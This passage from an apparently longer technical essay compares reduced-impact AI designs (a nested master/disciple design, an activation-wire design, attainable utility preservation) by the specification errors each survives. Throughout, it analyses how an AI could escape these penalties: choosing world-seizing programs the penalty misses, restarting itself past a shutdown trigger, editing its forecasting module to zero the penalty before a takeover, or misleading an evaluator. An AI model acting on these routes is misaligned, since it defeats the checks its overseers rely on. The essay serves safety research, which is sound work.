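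Conitzer's design requires something close to a list of dangerous capabilities, much like the list of harms that reduced-impact AI was supposed to make unnecessary. An incomplete list could still help, because an AI might develop a listed capability before one the designers had missed. The penalty designs need no such list, but a cleverer AI could make their designers' estimates of R wrong without anyone noticing.

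Both approaches also depend on how people react to a safe failure. Designers will be tempted to lower μ if a master writes an empty program, or to strengthen the inner enclosure and try again if Conitzer's AI shuts itself down. Conitzer warns that competing developers might keep strengthening it until an AI has dangerous capabilities but can no longer reach the switch. A shutdown is at least a clear warning that the AI has become more capable, whereas an empty program looks the same whether the master is too clever or μ is too high.

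## Which errors in the specification each design survives

Designers will probably get some part of any specification wrong. A design is easier to get right if it has few parts, and safer if the AI does nothing when one of them is faulty.

### What each design needs

Every design needs a bounded goal u and a weight μ. The table lists what else designers must supply for the nested design, the activation wire (Armstrong's self-counterfactual design) and attainable utility preservation.

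| | Nested | Activation wire | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as the AI's absence | Event X | Event X | A null action |
| Which part of the future counts | Everything after two hours | A slice 50 years ahead, with some noise | A discount factor and a number of simulated steps |
| How to measure the difference | A way to group and weight futures | A likelihood ratio | Auxiliary goals |
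| What makes the forecasts | The master's probability module | The AI's module and an idealised one | A world model or learned values |
| What the forecasts may use | – | Only what was known before the start | – |
| How the agent behaves in simulations | – | – | A policy, such as doing nothing |
| Physical precautions | A sealed master, a bomb and gas | A private room and an erased mind | – |

By this count, the activation wire needs six things and the other two designs need five each. The list covers every part of the problem identified in two reviews. Naiff and Goel divide the problem into a baseline, a measure of impact and a world model, while *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* divides it into a baseline, a measure and a weight.

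Some of the items counted are harder to specify than others. Event X, the box and the slice of the future are physical things that the AI has to identify correctly. A null action can be one of the agent's own commands, and an auxiliary goal can be a random formula applied to its own observations. In SafeLife, the auxiliary goal was a number with no obvious meaning. Attainable utility preservation is therefore the simplest of the three designs to write down. The nested design comes second, because the master doesn't have to ignore any information it has.

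Repairs to these designs add to what designers must specify correctly. *Challenges* objects to simulations in which the agent does nothing after its first action, because an agent that had just jumped couldn't prepare to land. It suggests simulating the agent's current policy instead. It also proposes a way to let an agent close a door it has opened without encouraging it to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Designers would have to supply a diagram of causes and effects, and the agent could offset anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This method only works for tasks with a definite end.

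In the discussion under *Reduced impact AI*, a commenter doubted that reduced impact was any easier to achieve than coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that does what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. The commenter argued that designers who could make an AI refer to arbitrary physical data and reason about an idealised version of itself would already have done much of the work that Yudkowsky's proposal requires. Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky's proposal requires solving moral problems, while reduced impact "requires that we solve physics and position". This is a good reason to think reduced impact is simpler, but it also means mistakes about physics and position could be serious.

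### When the physics is wrong

In the discussion of the nested design, Armstrong conceded that his definitions would fail if the physics behind them was wrong. A commenter called Larks thought such an error was likely. Yudkowsky focused instead on whether the system would be searching for flaws.

Yudkowsky's question matters more than the size of the error. Newton's physics is slightly wrong, but bridges designed with it stay up because nothing in a bridge searches for the cases where the theory fails. But the master compares every program it can think of. If R fails to record the effects of just one world-seizing program, that program scores about 0.50 and the modest program scores 0.47, so the master writes the world-seizing one.

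The activation wire has the same problem. Armstrong assumed general relativity and set aside complications such as black holes. If the AI found a way around the slice, its actions on the other side would not count.

An AI might also stop using the concepts its designers used to define the penalty. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that replaces its ontology, meaning the kinds of things its model of the world contains. If its goal refers to the old kinds of things, the agent can't evaluate that goal without somehow translating it into the new ontology. The same applies to the penalty R, because Armstrong defined the slice by the positions and velocities of particles, and a better theory might have no particles.

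A goal defined entirely by what the agent perceives still applies when the agent's theories change, because the set of possible perceptions stays the same. But people care about the world, and perceptions are only a proxy for it. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly define stock prices as the signal on one wire, although the AI still has to find the right wire.

Even a successful translation could change what counts as a large impact. Naiff and Goel compare this to losing religious faith, after which private blasphemy no longer seems to matter much. *Challenges* points out that a more advanced AI might benefit from changing the features it uses to describe the world. Designers who had chosen coarse features to hide butterfly effects would then no longer control how coarse the features were.

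Attainable utility preservation is less exposed because its null action and auxiliary goals need not mention physics, but it can miss harm the agent doesn't observe. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that existing impact measures suit only fairly simple environments, such as gridworlds, because they require observable states. Overman and Bayati have since used a related penalty with language models, but their penalty relied on other models' ratings of each action.

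*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* deals with hidden states by using the agent's beliefs. The penalty is the average change in the expected score on each auxiliary goal:

R = (1/k) Σ |E(uᵢ | beliefs before) − E(uᵢ | beliefs after)|,

where k is the number of auxiliary goals. This allows for uncertainty, but it can also penalise learning. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 if a valve is open and 0 if it is closed, and the agent thinks either is equally likely. If a person's reply reveals that the valve is open, the expected score rises from 0.5 to 1. R is then 0.5, although nobody has touched the valve. An agent with this penalty might avoid finding things out.

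### When the AI picks out the wrong event

Suppose the master takes some other fair coin for X. The disciple's chance of running then differs less between heads and tails than it should, and R shrinks in proportion. With the same two programs as before and μ set at 1, the scores are:

| How often the wrong coin agrees with X | Modest program | World-seizing program |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.47 | −1.48 |
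| 75% | 0.48 | −0.49 |
| 60% | 0.486 | 0.104 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.49995 |

The design tolerates a large error, since the master chooses the modest program as long as the two coins agree more than about 50.3% of the time. But the most natural kind of mistake is for the master to pick a coin that has nothing to do with X. The coins then agree 50% of the time, R is zero for every program, and the master chooses the takeover.

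Swapping the two results of X does no harm in the nested design, because R ignores the sign of each difference. With the activation wire, the same mistake removes the penalty. The AI should average p₁/p₀, where p₁ is the probability of a future if it runs and p₀ is the probability if it doesn't. If it has the labels the wrong way round, it averages p₀/p₁ instead. It still weights each future by p₁, so the average is

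Σ p₁ × p₀/p₁ = Σ p₀ = 1

for every plan, including a takeover. Designers could guard against this by adding the two ratios together, so that swapping them would make no difference.

The AI in the activation-wire design also has to identify itself as the one that X switches on. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* imagined the AI using its output to aim the laser at the wire, past the point where X could block the signal, switching itself back on. The restarted AI might conclude that it had started without X and that the restrictions were meant for a different AI. Armstrong said a related trick sounded like anthropic reasoning, which he had banned.

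The ban doesn't fully deal with the restart. The AI's message is exempt from the penalty, so in the baseline the gas sends the same message, the laser hits the same wire, and the AI starts there too. Both worlds then contain a running AI, so its effects cancel out. Designers would have to exclude such messages from the allowed range.

The commenter proposed a baseline that refers to the AI's room instead of the AI. The penalty would compare the later world with one where the room's contents had stayed as they were at the start. The AI would need to identify only the room, and it wouldn't matter if the AI had started by accident or run twice. Armstrong didn't think this added much to the comparison between X and ¬X, but said he might be wrong.

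The master in the nested design has an advantage here because it runs whichever way the coin falls. R therefore doesn't refer to it, and the master could calculate R correctly even if it were wrong about its own identity.

With attainable utility preservation, the corresponding mistake is to choose a null action that does harm. *Challenges* describes finding a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem. Comparing the agent with one that never acted can also be unsafe. If the agent takes over from a human driver on a motorway, the car is already moving, so an agent that never acts will crash it. Any plan that also ends in a crash would then look harmless.

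### When the AI changes its own forecasts

Armstrong and Levinstein point out that R is not a utility function, because it depends on the AI's own probability estimates. They expect any goal that isn't a utility function to be unstable, meaning that the agent will try to change it. Combining R with an ordinary goal doesn't help, because a stable goal plus an unstable one is unstable. By contrast, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proves that, under certain conditions, agents that maximise a utility function will not choose to modify it.

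The hurricane that will strike one of a hundred coasts shows how such instability could arise. On Monday, an AI plans to steer the storm on Friday towards whichever coast is then most convenient. It doesn't yet know which coast that will be, so R is zero. By Friday it knows, and steering the storm would raise that coast's probability from 1% to 100% and lower each of the other 99 from 1% to zero, giving an R of 1.98. An AI that recalculates R on Friday will abandon the plan, so on Monday it has a reason to prevent itself from recalculating.

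The master avoids this conflict because it makes only one decision. The activation wire also avoids it as long as the AI keeps using the information it had before the start, but a self-counterfactual AI that updates its baseline still faces the conflict. With attainable utility preservation and the one-step baseline, the penalty for each action in each state is a fixed number once designers have chosen the auxiliary goals. The penalty can therefore be part of an ordinary reward, so this argument for instability doesn't apply.

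An AI might also tamper with its forecasts to lower the penalty. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of agent, which would treat this option differently. Suppose an AI can take over the world, with a u of 0.9999 and an R of 1.978, or can first edit its probability module so that it always gives the same forecast for X and ¬X:

- A hedonistic agent judges the future by the goal it will have then. After the edit, R will be zero, so the takeover scores 0.9999 instead of −0.98, and the agent makes the edit.
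- A realistic agent foresees the edit but judges it by its present goal. The takeover scores −0.98 with or without the edit, so it gains nothing from editing.
- An ignorant agent also uses its present goal but doesn't foresee that it could change itself. It has no reason to make the edit, but might make it by accident.

Armstrong and Levinstein offer the partial reassurance that an AI committed to low impact will keep its future versions committed to it. This therefore holds for a realistic agent, but they worry that sloppy programming could produce something other than a realistic agent. For example, the AI might leave the module alone but change how it processes information before the module receives it, or it might have implicit probability estimates outside the module.

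Elithrion, a commenter on the nested design, also proposed defining the probability module by its code, which removes the benefit of editing the working copy. *Core Safety Values* describes a similar approach, in which the safety goals are built into the agent and copied unchanged into any agent it creates.

The disadvantage is that a fixed module can't improve. As the rest of the AI learned more about the world, it could find plans whose effects the old module failed to predict, so R would be low for those plans. If designers let the AI replace the module, they need a rule for telling an improvement from tampering. Armstrong expected his formula to need changes before it could allow reasonable self-improvement.

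The activation wire design has a second module that needs protection, the idealised investigator. Another commenter on *Reduced impact AI* suggested that the AI could fill the future with evidence designed to mislead the investigator, perhaps by exploiting some unknown weakness in how the investigator updates its beliefs. Armstrong doubted this would work, because the investigator is a theoretical construction with as much power as it needs, so nothing in the world can physically attack it. He still thought the general worry deserved more consideration.

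The nested design is the easiest to fix. The master finishes before the toss, so designers can define R as the module's output at a time when no disciple exists. A disciple could then alter the master's hardware without changing the R that determined the master's choice. Designers can't define R this way for a single AI that keeps recalculating.

Checking an altered AI afterwards is much harder. *Core Safety Values* proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break its safety rules. An agent could do nothing until some other program halts, and then do something catastrophic. A checker that worked on every agent could therefore tell whether any program halts, which is impossible. A program can efficiently check a limited number of steps, but an agent could wait until after those steps to cause harm. Some agents may still be easy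 to verify, so this is mainly an argument for preventing tampering.

### When training produces only roughly the right goal

If designers train an AI instead of writing its goal by hand, it may learn a slightly different R from the one they intended. Overestimates of impact only make the AI less useful, but even rare underestimates are dangerous when the AI's search is powerful.

Suppose a master considers a million world-seizing programs, each with a true R of 1.978. It has learned the right value for all but one, and gives that one an R of zero. Its average error is about 0.000002, but the misjudged program scores highest, so the master writes it. Tests on randomly chosen programs would almost certainly miss the error.

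*Core Safety Values* has a theorem about learned goals. In its simplest version, an AI has one chance to act, wait for human approval or shut itself down. It fails if it doesn't wait, tells a lie or does something irreversible. The probability of failure is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × goal error),

where C depends on how far apart the designers set the weights on the different goals. For example, if C is 3, the planning error is 0.001 and the goal error is 0.002, the AI fails at most 2.7% of the time.

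The abstract describes the learning error as a mean squared error, but the theorem requires the error to be small in every situation, not just on average. The theorem would therefore not protect against errors if even one program in a million is misjudged.

The theorem's version for several rounds is much weaker. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and W is the total weight on all the goals. One of these margins can't be larger than the weight on low impact, and W is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, so a reward one step away must count for less than a ninth of the same reward now. With γ at 0.1, the bound for ten rounds also includes a factor of about 1.1 billion. As it stands, the theorem establishes almost nothing about agents that plan ahead.

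Experiments with ability-based penalties give some idea of how approximation affects them. Krakovna and colleagues' neural-network agent failed only mildly, by misplacing boxes, but it was weak and its world contained little it could damage. In the self-counterfactual design, the AI also has to learn to ignore the fact that it is running, which Christian and Mazor's results suggest may be hard.

*Challenges* suggests that an AI could treat a high penalty as a reason to ask people for feedback. This would correct overestimates and make the AI more useful. It wouldn't find the misjudged program, because its penalty is low.

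### The designs compared

The table covers only these errors. A design that survives them could still fail because of an omitted variable, a misjudgement of the AI's capability or, for attainable utility preservation, a subagent.

| Error | Nested | Self-counterfactual | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physics is wrong | **Dangerous:** the master may find a program whose effects R doesn't record | **Dangerous:** the AI may find a way around the slice | **Unknown:** the definitions need no physics, but the penalty can miss unobserved harm |
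| The AI has the wrong X or a harmful null action | **Dangerous:** an unrelated event makes R zero for every program | **Dangerous:** an unrelated event, or just swapped labels, makes the penalty the same for every plan | **Dangerous:** harm that the null action would also cause has no penalty |
| The AI misidentifies itself | **Safe:** R doesn't refer to the master | **Dangerous:** a restarted AI may think the restrictions don't apply to it | **Unknown:** the agent needs to know only its own commands, but may misjudge which abilities are its own |
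| The AI alters its forecasts | **Safe** if R uses only forecasts from before the toss | **Dangerous** if the AI judges plans by its altered forecasts | **Unknown:** the penalty can be an ordinary reward, but an agent might alter its learned values |
| The AI learns only roughly the right goal | **Dangerous:** one underestimate among many programs is enough | **Dangerous:** the same search applies, and the AI may also learn the wrong baseline | **Unknown:** failures were mild in small worlds, and the theorem covers only very short-sighted agents |
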